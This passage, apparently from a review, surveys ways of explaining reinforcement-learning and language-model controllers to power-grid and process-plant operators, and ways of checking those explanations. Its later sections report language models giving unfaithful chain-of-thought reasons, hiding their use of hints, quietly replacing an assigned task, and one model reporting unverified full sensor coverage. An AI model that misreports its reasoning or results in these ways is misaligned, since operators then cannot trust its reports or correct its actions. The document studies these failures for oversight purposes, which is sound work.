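Splitting the reward into its parts also shows trade-offs that the total hides. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini describe a controller for a small test grid that sets six continuous values for generators every five minutes. Its reward is partly made up of half of an overload score between −1 and 1, plus half of a cost score between −1 and 0. Suppose one action scores 0.6 on overloads and −0.4 on cost, while another scores 0.2 and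 0. Both contribute 0.1 to the total, but only the first pays for extra line capacity. An operator might clearly prefer one of them. However, the overload score is still one number for the whole grid, so it can hide a new overload.

A split also leaves out anything missing from the reward. Bezold and colleagues use a reward with terms for the cost of electricity, for pressure above a reference value, and for switching a compressor too often. As printed, it has no term for pressure that is too low, although they report that the controller learned to avoid it. In a split of this reward, a dangerous drop in pressure would appear only as a saving on electricity.

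Late effects almost disappear from the table. Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.9 for each 20-second step, so a reward counts for 35 per cent of its value after 200 seconds and about 4 per cent after ten minutes. These settings may be adequate for small tanks. On a slow distillation column, the effect on the product would vanish from both the table and the controller's own calculation.

### Counterfactuals

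A counterfactual explanation can show what the controller would have done in a different state. For a yes-or-no decision, such as a loan approval, the explanation is the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the answer. Continuous outputs have no such turning point, because almost any change in a measurement moves them a little. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) therefore searches for a state that is close to the present one, differs from it in few inputs, and leads to a very different action. An operator can also name an action and ask for the nearest state in which the controller would have chosen a similar one.

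Gjærum and colleagues use a linear model tree to find a candidate state, give that state to the network, and report the network's own action. Because the action comes from the network, a poor tree can make the example unhelpful but not false. The search took 0.036 seconds on average for the docking ship. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, note that two other methods for finding counterfactuals cannot handle several continuous outputs.

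The search can also return a state that cannot exist. Gjærum and colleagues' second test used a pendulum whose position the controller reads as two coordinates. If the search changes only one of them, the end of the pendulum almost always leaves the circle it has to swing on. Describing the position by its angle, or adding the equation of the circle as a constraint, prevents this. Grids have the same problem on a larger scale. "If line 3 had carried 20 megawatts less" describes an impossible state unless some generator, load, switch or other line also changes.

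Gjærum and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to advise a robot's user to change the state. Such advice is more useful to plant operators, because they can change setpoints. Operators who doubt a meter can also ask what the controller would have done with a different reading. If the action stays the same, the meter matters less.

Counterfactual explanations are still rare for trained controllers. Saulières (2026) covers more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and notes that counterfactuals are under-represented. Marzari and colleagues call explainability an open challenge for grid control and plan to work on counterfactuals, but their paper presents none.

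An operator who has to approve an action usually needs the other kind of counterfactual, which changes the action and shows how the plant would respond. TalkToAgent offers three versions.

In Kim and colleagues' example, the user asks why the controller doesn't hold the voltage at 2.5 for pump 1 and 7.5 for pump 2 for 200 seconds. The system simulates this, returns control to the trained controller after the 200 seconds, and plots the result alongside the controller's own run. With the fixed voltages, tank 1 overshot its setpoint and tank 2 fell short. The written answer is 92 words long but includes no tank levels, so an operator would have to read the size of the difference off the plot.

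**Another style of behaviour.** Operators may want something "more conservative" without having particular voltages in mind. The system turns such words into numbers with a smoothing formula,

new action now = new action one step ago + α × (original action now − new action one step ago).

The language model sets α between 0 and 1 when the user asks for "conservative" or "calm" behaviour, and above 1 for "aggressive" or "bold" behaviour. Suppose a pump has been running at 4 volts and the controller's output rises to 8 and stays there. With α = 0.3, the pump goes to 5.2 volts, then 6.04, then 6.63. With α = 1.5, it jumps to 10, drops back to 7, and rises to 8.5. A second formula produces "opposite" behaviour by reflecting the voltages around their starting value.

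The formula defines caution as slowness. But an operator who asks for a conservative action may want to keep a tank further from overflowing, and a pump that reacts slowly could bring the tank closer to overflowing.

**Another policy.** The user can describe a different rule, and a language model writes it as code. In the example, each pump switches between 8 volts and 1 volt depending on the error in the tank with the same number. The levels overshot and took longer to settle than under the trained controller. But according to the attributions, the trained controller was using pump 1 mainly for tank 2 and pump 2 mainly for tank 1. The rule may have performed poorly because it paired the pumps with the wrong tanks, and an on-off rule with the pairs swapped might have done better.

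Kim and colleagues also instruct the code-writing model to refuse requests for model predictive control or for PID control, the simple feedback loops that run most of the chemical industry. So an operator cannot ask what the plant's previous controller would have done, which is probably the comparison they would find most natural.

In all three examples the answer favours the trained controller. This is expected, because the system judges the alternatives mainly by the reward that the controller learned to maximise, in the kind of simulation it was trained on. An alternative can score better on that reward only where the training did not fully maximise it. Any fault in the reward or the simulator therefore also affects the comparison.

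One answer also omits a benefit of the alternative. The user proposes the opposite action to stop tank 1 from moving the wrong way. In the body of the paper, Kim and colleagues report that this helped tank 1 immediately but worsened the inverse response in tank 2 and made control poorer overall. The full answer in their supplement mentions only harm: the opposite action "amplifies the inverse response, destabilizing both h1 and h2" (the two levels). The controller was probably right, but an operator who had proposed the opposite action would not have learned from this answer that it helped tank 1 as intended.

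### What Kim and colleagues tested

TalkToAgent divides the work among five language-model roles. A coordinator matches the user's question to a tool and fills in its settings. A coder writes the code for split rewards and new policies. An evaluator checks whether a new policy does what the user wanted, and a debugger advises the coder when something fails. An explainer then turns the resulting plots into text of at most 200 tokens (roughly 150 words).

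Kim and colleagues report that their system, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, matched questions to tools with a headline accuracy of 96.7 per cent, which corresponds to three mismatches in their own set of 90 example questions. In their detailed results, averaged over ten runs, accuracy was 97.5 per cent when the prompt included a few solved examples and 96.6 per cent without them. The smallest model they tested scored 88.7 and 85.0 per cent respectively. Most of the errors involved requests about style, such as "keep the same action", which another tool could often have handled as well. GPT-4.1 filled in the tools' settings correctly every time.

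The test for new policies had seven rounds of ten requests, with up to ten attempts at each request. The debugger markedly reduced both attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same error.

These tests show that a question usually leads to the right calculation, which is a real benefit to users who don't know the methods by name. They don't establish whether the resulting text is correct or helps anyone decide. Kim and colleagues judged the answers accurate and intuitive by reading examples beside the plots, without scoring them. Although the paper's title describes the explanations as "human-centric", it reports no test with operators or other users. The wording of an answer can also change from one run to the next, even when the calculation stays the same.

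### Controllers that people can read

An engineer can build a readable controller instead of explaining an unreadable one. Saulières lists 54 papers on policies that are understandable by their form, including rules, decision trees, equations and short programs. Another 34 fit a readable copy to an opaque policy, as in the docking work. The copy can differ from the controller it explains, a problem operators avoid when they can read the controller's own policy.

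A model tree can be too large for an operator to follow. The linear model tree for the docking ship could in principle steer the ship itself, which would make the explanation exact. But it has 312 branch ends with five formulas each, 1,560 in total. An operator could follow the branch in use at a given moment but could hardly work out from the whole tree what the ship would do next.

Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, start from a form that plant operators already use. Chemical plants make many products in batches by following a recipe: feed the reactor until its contents reach a certain mass, hold a certain temperature, and so on. Beneath the recipe, PID controllers keep the temperature at its setpoint by the rule

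input = usual input + K_P × error + K_I × accumulated error + K_D × rate of change of the error.

The three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, determine how strongly the controller reacts. Experts normally choose the recipe's values and the gains from experience. Brandner and Lucia keep the recipe and the PID controllers and use reinforcement learning only to choose these values and gains.

The example is a simulated polymerisation reactor whose three inputs are the feed and the temperatures of two water supplies. The recipe has 14 numbers in three phases, with K_D set to zero throughout.

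| Phase | Numbers the trained network chooses |
|---|---|
| 1 | How fast the feed rises, reactor temperature, two gains, total mass that ends the phase |
| 2 | How fast the feed rises, reactor temperature, two gains, maximum feed, maximum time |
| 3 | Reactor temperature, two gains |

The network chooses the numbers for each phase from the state of the reactor just before that phase begins. An operator would therefore approve three short vectors per batch, with five, six and three entries. A controller that set the three inputs directly every 30 seconds would produce 360 numbers an hour. The operator can also see from the recipe what the controller is set to do until the end of the phase, which a single direct action does not show.

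Eight of the 14 numbers are masses, temperatures, times and feed rates that an operator can compare with earlier batches. The other six are gains, and few operators could judge from its value alone whether a gain is safe. The recipe also doesn't include the reasons for its numbers, which a neural network picks. An operator who wants to know why the temperature is two degrees higher than last time would still need an attribution or a counterfactual.

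Brandner and Lucia compared the methods on 50 simulated batches. On average, the learned recipes finished more than an hour sooner than a hand-tuned recipe with fixed values, and they broke no limits. Networks trained to set the inputs directly did much worse, so the recipes' readability did not reduce performance compared with these networks. Of 288 such networks, only 58 completed all 50 batches within the five hours allowed for each. The one with the fewest violations still broke a limit in 1.54 per cent of the states it passed through, and was slower than the fixed recipe.

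The recipe was somewhat slower than model predictive control, which uses a model of the reactor to re-solve an optimisation problem at every step and had the shortest average batch time. However, that controller had an exact model, and Brandner and Lucia note that suitable models are often missing or inexact in practice. The recipe also had an advantage, because they based its shape on what a predictive controller had done with this reactor, so the learning started from a good outline. A plant without such a solution might have to start from a worse recipe and lose more performance.

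All of these results come from simulation. Brandner and Lucia argue that the recipes are easy to interpret because they keep a familiar structure, but they did not ask operators to read one or find a mistake in it. The approach also requires a process that runs in phases, and a power grid or continuous refinery unit has no ready-made recipe of this kind.

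## Writing the text and testing that it is true

Attributions, simulated outcomes and counterfactuals are all numbers. An engineer can turn them into a justification by writing a template, a fixed sentence with gaps for the numbers, or by giving them to a language model and asking for a paragraph. A template can state only what its author planned for. A language model can connect the numbers to each other and to the physics of the plant, but it can also add statements that the numbers don't support.

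### From attributions to a paragraph

*XRL-LLM* (Jadhav, Sevak and Bui, 2026) used a language model to explain voltage control on a simulated distribution network, the kind that carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. The network has 33 buses, or connection points, on a line with side branches and no loops. Voltage drops along the line, more steeply when demand is high, and should stay within 5 per cent of its nominal value at every bus.

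A controller trained by reinforcement learning reads 37 numbers, which give the voltage at each bus and the settings of four devices, and picks one of nine actions. It can switch either of two capacitor banks on or off (a capacitor bank raises the voltage around it), move either of two transformer taps up or down a step, or do nothing. In 50 test runs it reduced the number of buses outside the limits by 90.5 per cent.

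For each action, the system estimates a Shapley value for every input and keeps the three with the largest absolute values. It puts them into a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt also includes the voltage at every bus, the action in words, the network's voltage limits, what each device does, and which buses connect to which. The model has to return the current situation, the reason for the action, its expected effect on the voltages, and the buses the operator should keep watching.

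The prompt does not include the voltages after the action, although the researchers had a simulator that could compute them. The model has to write about the expected effect from general knowledge, so the statement that would most help an operator judge the action has the least support.

One of the paper's own examples is wrong for the standard 33-bus network. According to the text, heavy loading of the branch downstream of bus 17 causes the low voltage there, and the capacitor bank at bus 24 should provide local support. Jadhav and colleagues say that bus 24 lies downstream of bus 17. In the standard network, bus 17 is at the far end of the main line, with nothing beyond it, and bus 24 is at the end of a side branch that leaves the main line near the substation. A capacitor bank at bus 24 could raise the voltage at bus 17 only slightly, through the short stretch of line that the two share.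 An operator without the network diagram to hand would have no reason to doubt the example, because it reads like competent engineering.

### What the grades measure

Jadhav and colleagues compared these texts in 30 scenarios with a ranked list of the three attributions and with a template that produced sentences such as "The primary factor is Bus 17 voltage at 0.93 p.u." and added that this was below the limit. GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote the texts, also graded all three versions from 1 to 5.

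| Quality | Raw attributions | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.82 | 3.32 | 4.12 |
| Actionability | 1.64 | 2.35 | 4.29 |
| Completeness | 2.24 | 2.83 | 4.17 |
| Conciseness | 3.15 | 3.86 | 3.96 |
| Overall | 2.46 | 3.09 | 4.13 |

Nearly half of the language model's lead over the template comes from actionability, which means whether an operator can tell from the text what to do next. The template was unlikely to score well on this because it contained no advice or information about the devices. In a separate test on 15 scenarios with critical load, the language model scored 4.23 with the background information in its prompt and 2.80 without it. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from the information in the prompt, some of which a better template could also have included.

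The template and the ranked list scored lower for accuracy than the free text, which is odd because only the free text could contain invented facts. The template copies a voltage and a limit from the data, so the only part that could realistically be wrong is its claim that this voltage is the primary factor. The ranked list contains even fewer claims. The grader may have marked these short versions down for what they left out, because the instructions were to judge whether a text correctly describes the grid, the action and the physical relationship between them. Whatever the reason, the score of 4.12 out of 5 does not measure how many statements were true.

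The number of attributions in the prompt also affected the grades. The overall score was 3.51 with one attribution, 4.15 with three, 4.03 with five and 3.57 with ten. With one, the texts were concise but incomplete. With ten, accuracy fell from 4.08 to 3.60, and Jadhav and colleagues suspect the model invented connections between inputs that had barely mattered. Three may be the right number for a controller that adjusts one device at a time, but it is unlikely to be enough for an action vector with fifty entries.

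To support grading by a language model, Jadhav and colleagues cite a rank correlation of about 0.51 with human judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement. That figure comes from grading document summaries, which is a different task from spotting a capacitor bank on the wrong branch. No operators took part in the study.

### Changing the load and asking again

Even a reliable grade for the text would not show whether the attributions behind it are right. Jadhav and colleagues tested the attributions separately, with a simulation. Suppose the highest score belongs to the voltage at bus 17. The test then has three steps:

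1. Change the load at bus 17 in the simulated network so that the voltage there moves towards its nominal value.
2. Solve the power flow again, which gives new voltages at all 33 buses.
3. Give the new state to the controller and see whether it picks a different action.

To test whether the voltage at bus 17 drove an action, engineers can solve the power flow again with a different voltage there and rerun the controller. If the action changes, the attribution counts as faithful, and if it stays the same, the voltage probably wasn't decisive. Solving the power flow again keeps the new state physically possible, whereas overwriting a single voltage reading would not.

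When the researchers tested each of the top three inputs on its own, the action changed in 52 per cent of cases under light load and 81 per cent under critical load, or 66 per cent overall. For the top input alone, the figure under critical load was 86 per cent. Under light load, correcting an input that the system had given as a reason left the action unchanged almost half the time.

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that attributions are most reliable when the grid is under the most stress, which is also when operators most need them. But the result could also arise because voltages are further from nominal under critical load, so bringing one back takes a larger change in load and disturbs more of the network. The controller might then switch to another action regardless of which bus ranked highest. To rule this out, the researchers would have to run the same test on buses with low scores.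 If changing those also altered the action in, say, 75 per cent of cases, a result of 81 per cent would be weak evidence that the attributions are reliable.

Their comparison of three attribution methods comes closest to such a baseline. The action changed in 65 per cent of cases for the inputs that Shapley values ranked highest, 53 per cent for those from a local linear approximation called LIME, and 46 per cent for those from gradients. Shapley values seem to find inputs that matter more, but the action also changed almost half the time with gradients, the weakest method.

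This comparison is also the best evidence against relying on the grades, since a language model can evidently write a convincing paragraph from poor reasons. The texts written from gradients scored 3.72 out of 5, although the attributions behind them failed the physical test more often than they passed it. That score is well above the template's 3.09 and only slightly below the 4.08 for texts based on Shapley values.

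The test is also easier to apply with nine separate actions, because the designer only has to check whether the controller picks the same one. With fifty continuous outputs, the designer would have to decide how large a movement in each output counts as a change, and compare that movement with the one after a similar disturbance elsewhere on the grid.

### What a changed action does not prove

Consider an invented text in the four-part format:

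"Bus 17 is at 0.93 of nominal voltage, below the limit of 0.95, so the controller switched on the capacitor bank at bus 12. The bank will bring bus 17 back within its limits. Buses 30 to 32 still need watching."

Suppose the attribution passes the test, meaning that the controller no longer picks the capacitor bank once the voltage at bus 17 is normal. This supports the second sentence, though not completely, because the voltages at neighbouring buses also changed. It does not support the other three. The first has to match the measurements. The third needs a simulation of the capacitor bank, whereas the test simulates a different load. The fourth, which advises watching buses 30 to 32, needs a simulation of their voltages after the action.

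The test also doesn't show that the action was a sensible response. A badly trained controller might lower a tap whenever the voltage at bus 17 is too low, which would reduce the voltage further. The attribution would still pass the test. Simulating the action would reveal the problem.

A language model can write its explanation from simulation results. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) describes a system that does this for restoring power after an outage. One call to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposes several plans, a power-flow program simulates each plan step by step, a second call picks a plan, and a third explains the choice. That third call receives the restored load and any violations for every plan. In the published example, the explanation was that the chosen plan restored a critical load with no overloads, and that the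 rejected plans restored less weighted load "or did not restore critical load".

These claims are relevant to approval, and a program could check them. But the example gives no figures for the loads, and because it uses "or", the operator can't tell which plan failed for which reason. The paper reports that every response on its largest test network had a valid format, but this does not show that the explanations were true.

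Chowdhury and Li argue that the explanation is "not a detached post-hoc narrative", since it uses the evidence available when the plan was chosen. This is better than writing from general knowledge, but the call that picks the plan returns only the plan's number and a confidence level. The call that writes the explanation has to infer why the plan was chosen, and it could give a good reason that played no part in the choice.

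### Data or memory

A language model may also write a plausible account of a plant that makes little use of the data. The 33-bus network is a common benchmark, so a model could have learned in training that its far buses have low voltage under heavy load. If it wrote this regardless of the data, it would usually be right, and would be wrong only on an unusual day, when the operator most needs the explanation.

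Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, tested for this with two simple simulated tasks, crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole and landing a spacecraft. They collected 91 failures of trained controllers, 47 on the lake and 44 in the landing task. GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 each explained every failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a longer one that included the task's documentation.

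The researchers then disguised the task for the 44 failed landings by removing every mention of its name, Lunar Lander, and reversing how the prompt presented the craft's position, speed and angle. The data still showed what had gone wrong, so a model that reads the data should do about as well as before. A model that instead recites what usually goes wrong in Lunar Lander should do worse.

When the task was disguised, correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 and rose for DeepSeek-R1. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues take this as a sign that the first two relied partly on memory and that DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the data. The differences were modest, and the researchers note that the disguise may not have hidden the task. Correctness could also fall for a model that relied on the data, because a task's name helps a reader understand what its numbers mean.

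The grades for conciseness and helpfulness are more worrying for a control room. When the task was disguised, GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 wrote less correct texts that scored higher on both. An operator who judged the texts by how clear and useful they seemed would have preferred the less correct ones.

GPT-5 graded the texts, including its own, so the grades could have been biased in its favour. The grading was stronger than XRL-LLM's in one respect, because GPT-5 scored correctness by comparing each text with an explanation written by a person. One of the researchers also read all the graded explanations and found the grades mostly reliable.

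An engineer could adapt the disguise to a plant by renaming the equipment, or by moving a capacitor bank to another bus in the simulated network and regenerating the text. If the text still gives the old location, the model isn't using the data.

### Comparing the model's reasons with a person's

Arka, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs*, compared a language model's rationales with human ones. Their system plans the repair of grid sensors after a disaster, when crews can restore only a few at a time. An optimiser chooses the sensors, and GPT-4o mini runs the optimiser and explains the result. An operator can then approve the plan or change it. The system divides the repairs among zones of the grid by a priority score,

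score = α × importance + β × (1 − observability),

where α and β add up to 1, and observability is the share of the zone's buses that working sensors cover.

A person wrote a reference rationale for each of eight steps in two simulated scenarios. The model's rationale counted as consistent if it introduced no unsupported sensor, bus or budget figures and either named the same priority zone or followed the same logic for dividing the repairs. All eight passed. The rule against unsupported figures is useful because a program could apply it to every text. Agreement with the human rationale is weaker evidence, because the person worked from the same outputs the model received. It shows that both interpreted the outputs the same way, but not that the plan was good.

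The comparison also counted two different reasons as consistent. In the first step of one scenario, every zone except zone 0 received one repair. The person's reason was that zone 0 had the lowest priority score, while the model's reason was that the other three zones were the least observable. These claims differ because, under the formula, zone 0 could have been the least observable of all and still scored lowest if it was unimportant enough.

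The model's answer to an operator's question has a similar problem. It named zone 2 as the least observable zone because it had only one working sensor. One sensor can cover a larger share of a small zone than two can cover of a large one, so the answer may have been right, but the sensor count alone doesn't establish it.

In the published example of a full step, the rationale explains why zone 0 needed a repair but not why the optimiser chose sensor 50 there. Still, the arrangement is much safer than relying on the model alone. When the researchers replaced the optimiser and the other programs with a single prompt, the model switched on all the failed sensors at once and reported unverified full coverage.

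### When the controller is a language model

A language model that chooses the action itself can also state its reasons, often in a chain of thought, the text it produces before its answer. Operators could easily take this text for a record of how the model made its decision.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reviews several years of evidence that a model's written reasoning may not be a faithful account of how it reached its answer. In tests from 2023 and 2025, researchers added a hint to a prompt, and models frequently used the hint without mentioning it. In a control room, the hint might be yesterday's plan, which the model could copy and then justify with today's line loadings. The paper also cites 2025 work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when a model needed it to reach the answer. But a 2026 study found that models can keep writing out reasons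 long after they have settled on an answer.

In their own experiment, Du and colleagues measured how much each step in the reasoning mattered. They cut the text off just before a step and had the model finish it 50 times, then did the same just after the step. They defined the step's importance as the difference in how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made an error. The first remark made no difference, but the second led to a wrong sign and raised the share of completions that reached the original answer from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

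Other language models then tried to pick out the important steps by reading the text. The more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. The reasoning came from small models solving mathematics problems, so the figures may not hold for large models controlling a grid. But an operator would face the same difficulty, because the wording of a reason may not show how much it mattered.

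A stated reason can also be consistent with the output and still mislead. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning of three models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source text. In 65.1 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81.3 per cent of cases. Claude's reasoning looks responsible, and only a reader who knows the original instruction can tell that the model replaced the task. Similarly, the explanation that a controller "kept line 2 well below its limit for safety" can mislead an operator who doesn't know that the controller was instructed to relieve line 1.

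Engineers can test a model's stated reasons much as Jadhav and colleagues tested attributions. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing the factor identified as decisive in the reasoning and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose a model lowers unit 1 in 47 of 50 runs, and the stated reason is the 530 megawatts on line 1. An engineer changes the demand in the simulator so that line 1 carries only 450 megawatts, solves the power flow again, and repeats the runs. If the model still lowers unit 1 in 45 of 50, the overload on line 1 didn't determine the decision. To look for unstated causes, the engineer changes something the text doesn't mention, such as yesterday's plan.

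No general score can replace such tests on the plant's own decisions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), even studies that check faithfulness measures against known answers depend on particular tasks, which limits how far their results apply to other tasks.

An operator can find out that an action is unworkable without knowing the model's reasons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu trained a language model to choose which lines to open when a utility cuts power to prevent wildfires. The model writes short commands without giving reasons, and a program checks that each line is available and that the plan opens no more than three lines. The power-flow calculation failed to find a solution for 50 per cent of the model's plans before training and 6.7 per cent after.

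A plan can have a power flow solution and still produce unacceptable voltages, so it needs further checks. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) warns against treating language models' outputs as reliable decision support in grid operation yet, and recommends combining the models with formal solvers and human oversight.

### Checking a text sentence by sentence

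None of these systems checks every sentence before an operator reads it, but together they contain most of what such a check would need. The five-generator example can show how it might work. There the controller relieves line 1 but pushes line 2 to 303 megawatts, over its limit of 300. Suppose a language model explains the action like this:

"Line 1 carries 530 MW, over its limit of 500. The controller lowered units 1 and 2 because of this overload. Line 1 will fall to 495 MW. All other lines stay within their limits. The plan supports a reliable energy supply."

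1. Split the text into single claims, and reject any equipment name or number that does not appear in the plant's records or the calculations. The first sentence contains two claims, a reading and a limit. A second language model can do the splitting but may miss a claim, so it is safer to have a program insert the numbers and let the model write only the words around them.

2. Check claims about the present against the data. The program should use the consistent state that the grid's software has estimated as well as the raw meter reading. Otherwise a false reading would confirm itself.

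3. Check claims about effects and limits by simulating the whole action vector, preferably in a different simulator from the one used to train the controller. Here the simulation confirms that line 1 falls to 495 megawatts. It also shows that the fourth sentence is false, because line 2 rises to 303.

4. Check each "because" against the controller. The program removes the overload on line 1 by changing demand, solves the power flow again, and sees whether the controller still lowers units 1 and 2. It then tries disturbances of similar size elsewhere. The claim passes only if removing the overload changes the two units clearly more than the other disturbances do.

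5. Delete claims that none of these checks can reach. The sentence about a reliable energy supply goes, as would the remarks about social benefits in the Hewlett Packard Enterprise example.

6. Compare the simulation with the text to find what is missing. Deleting the false fourth sentence would not tell the operator about line 2. The program therefore lists every limit that the action breaks or comes close to breaking, and adds any that the text omits: "Line 2 rises from 288 to 303 MW, over its limit of 300."

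The fourth step may take the longest, since it requires several new power flows and, if the controller is a language model, many runs for each. If there isn't time for it, the text should leave out the controller's reasons and keep the limits, because an operator needs to know about line 2 to refuse this action but doesn't need to know why the controller chose it.

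## Placing the text beside the operator's displays

Even a text that has passed every check competes with alarms, trends and plant diagrams for the operator's attention. If the evidence for its claims is on another screen, an operator who is short of time will probably accept the claims without checking them. The operators in Zhang and colleagues' study had trouble comparing sensors that they couldn't see together. Control-room researchers have mostly studied displays without written justifications, but their results are relevant to where the text should go and what a drawing can show instead.

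### What operators need in view

Operators in a process plant work mainly from mimics (diagrams of the pipes and vessels, with a value beside each), a list of alarms, and written procedures. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes two accidents in which these aids failed. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, overlapping mimics made some critical alarms hard to identify. At BP's Texas City refinery, where fires and explosions broke out in 2005, investigators found outdated procedures and frequent false alarms. A justification that opens in a window on top of a mimic could cause the same problem as at Buncefield, even if its wording is accurate.

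Operators also need to see whether an action has worked. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues followed up on their experiment in a simulated plant with *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024). They observed that participants who were unsure what their actions had achieved often thought them ineffective and switched to other procedures, some of them wrong. An operator who has just approved a controller's action is also unsure what it has achieved until the plant responds.

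Faults that nobody foresaw are harder to show. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) points out that conventional design methods identify only the information operators need for anticipated events. A controller's bad action is often unanticipated, because an engineer who had foreseen it would probably have added a limit to prevent it. The display therefore has to show relationships that hold whatever goes wrong, such as the conservation of mass and energy.

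### Drawing the balance

In 1992, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out a method for designing displays, called ecological interface design. The designer describes the plant at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts, and decides how the display will show each level.

| Level | In a cooling system |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the servers below their temperature limit at a low energy cost |
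| Balances | The heat that one stream of water gives off equals the heat that the other takes up |
| Functions | Pumping, heat exchange, storage |
| Equipment | Pump 2 at 70 per cent speed, valve 14 half open |
| Physical form | Where pump 2 stands and how its pipes run |

An operator moves up a level to see why something is there and down a level to see how it works. Mimics mostly show equipment. A written justification tends to go straight from the equipment to the purpose, as in "pump 2 runs faster to keep the servers cool", and skip the balances, where many errors would show up.

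Suppose hot water from the servers passes through a heat exchanger and warms a separate stream of cold water. (The numbers are invented.) The display lists six readings. The hot water flows at 20 kilograms a second, enters at 80 degrees and leaves at 60. The cold water flows at 30 kilograms a second, enters at 25 degrees and leaves at 35. Every reading is within its alarm limits. A kilogram of water gives off or takes up about 4.2 kilojoules for each degree, so the two streams exchange

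hot side: 20 × 4.2 × (80 − 60) = 1,680 kW,

cold side: 30 × 4.2 × (35 − 25) = 1,260 kW.

If conditions are steady and little heat escapes from the exchanger, these figures should be equal. The missing 420 kilowatts mean that a reading is wrong or that water is leaking. For example, if the hot-water meter reads 20 when the true flow is 15, correcting it makes both figures 1,260 kilowatts.

Few operators would do this multiplication during a shift. A display can do it for them and draw the two amounts of heat as bars, with a line joining their tops. The line is level when the exchanger is in balance and slopes when it isn't. The drawing also helps operators distinguish two of the faults that Ashcraft, the Dow engineer, worried they would confuse. A fouled heat exchanger transfers less heat, so both bars shrink and the line stays level, while a faulty instrument usually makes the line slope.

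Suppose the controller speeds up a pump and the text reads, "Cooling increased because the heat load is 1,680 kW." This statement agrees with the hot-side readings and the controller's reasons, so it could pass a check against the data, but the sloping line would still give the operator grounds to object. On a grid, the power flowing into each substation must equal the power flowing out, so a false reading of 58 megawatts on a line with open breakers would leave a gap of about that size between the two.

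A balance can close perfectly while a line is overloaded, so the display also has to mark operating limits. A balance drawn from present readings describes the plant before the action. To help the operator decide whether to approve it, the display also has to show the predicted state, so the operator again depends on a simulation.

### A test with licensed nuclear crews

Lau and colleagues tested ecological displays at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, in a full-scope simulator of a working 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor. Six licensed crews from that reactor's plant took part, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the six turbine operators.

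The crews used three kinds of display. The traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's old wall panels. The advanced displays kept the same diagrams but added small trend graphs and other graphics that process experts had chosen. The ecological displays showed the plant's balances graphically, and operators used the traditional displays for anything these didn't cover. After six hours of training and a one-hour refresher, each crew worked through six scenarios, two with each kind of display. One scenario in each pair was a disturbance that the plant's procedures could resolve, and the other was an unfamiliar fault that no procedure covered.

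Each scenario had a detection phase of five to ten minutes, up to about the first alarm, then a mitigation phase that usually lasted 30 to 40 minutes. Process experts wrote down beforehand what a good operator would do, and one of them awarded points as the operators worked. Lau and colleagues then adjusted the scores statistically for workload.

The ecological displays had a marked advantage in the detection phase of the unfamiliar scenarios, but the displays made little difference in the other three combinations of scenario and phase. The interaction between display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12 per cent of the variance in the scores. Averaged over all conditions, the displays did not differ significantly (p = 0.41).

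Lau and colleagues had expected the advantage to continue after the alarm in the unfamiliar scenarios. To explain why it did not, they suggest that mitigation involves more routine work and that operators entered their control actions the same way on all the displays. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. The pattern also appeared in only one combination out of four, with six crews, so it needs replication.

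The displays helped when crews had neither an alarm nor a procedure, which is also the situation most relevant to approving a controller's action. Before a bad action takes effect, no alarm has sounded for the damage it would do, and there may be no procedure for the fault behind it. But the crews were watching for plant disturbances, not judging proposed actions, and the displays carried no justifications.

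### Showing what the automation is doing

A drawn balance shows the state of the plant but not the purpose of the controller's actions. Human-factors researchers use "transparency" to mean showing operators what automation is doing, why, and with what expected result. Network engineers use the same word for technology that works so smoothly that nobody notices it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a review for Idaho National Laboratory, calls the first "seeing into" the automation and the second "seeing through" it.

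The most prominent model of seeing into automation has three levels. Chen and colleagues developed it for people who work with independent computer agents in military command. A display first gives the agent's goals and current actions, then its reasons, and finally the outcomes it projects. In the five-generator example, where relieving line 1 overloads line 2, the display would show:

- goals and actions: relieve line 1 by lowering units 1 and 2 and raising units 3, 4 and 5,
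- reasons: line 1 carries 530 megawatts against a limit of 500,
- projected outcomes: line 1 falls to 495 megawatts and line 2 rises to 303, over its limit of 300.

An operator would learn of the new overload only from the projected outcomes, so a display that showed the reasons without those outcomes would make the bad action look justified.

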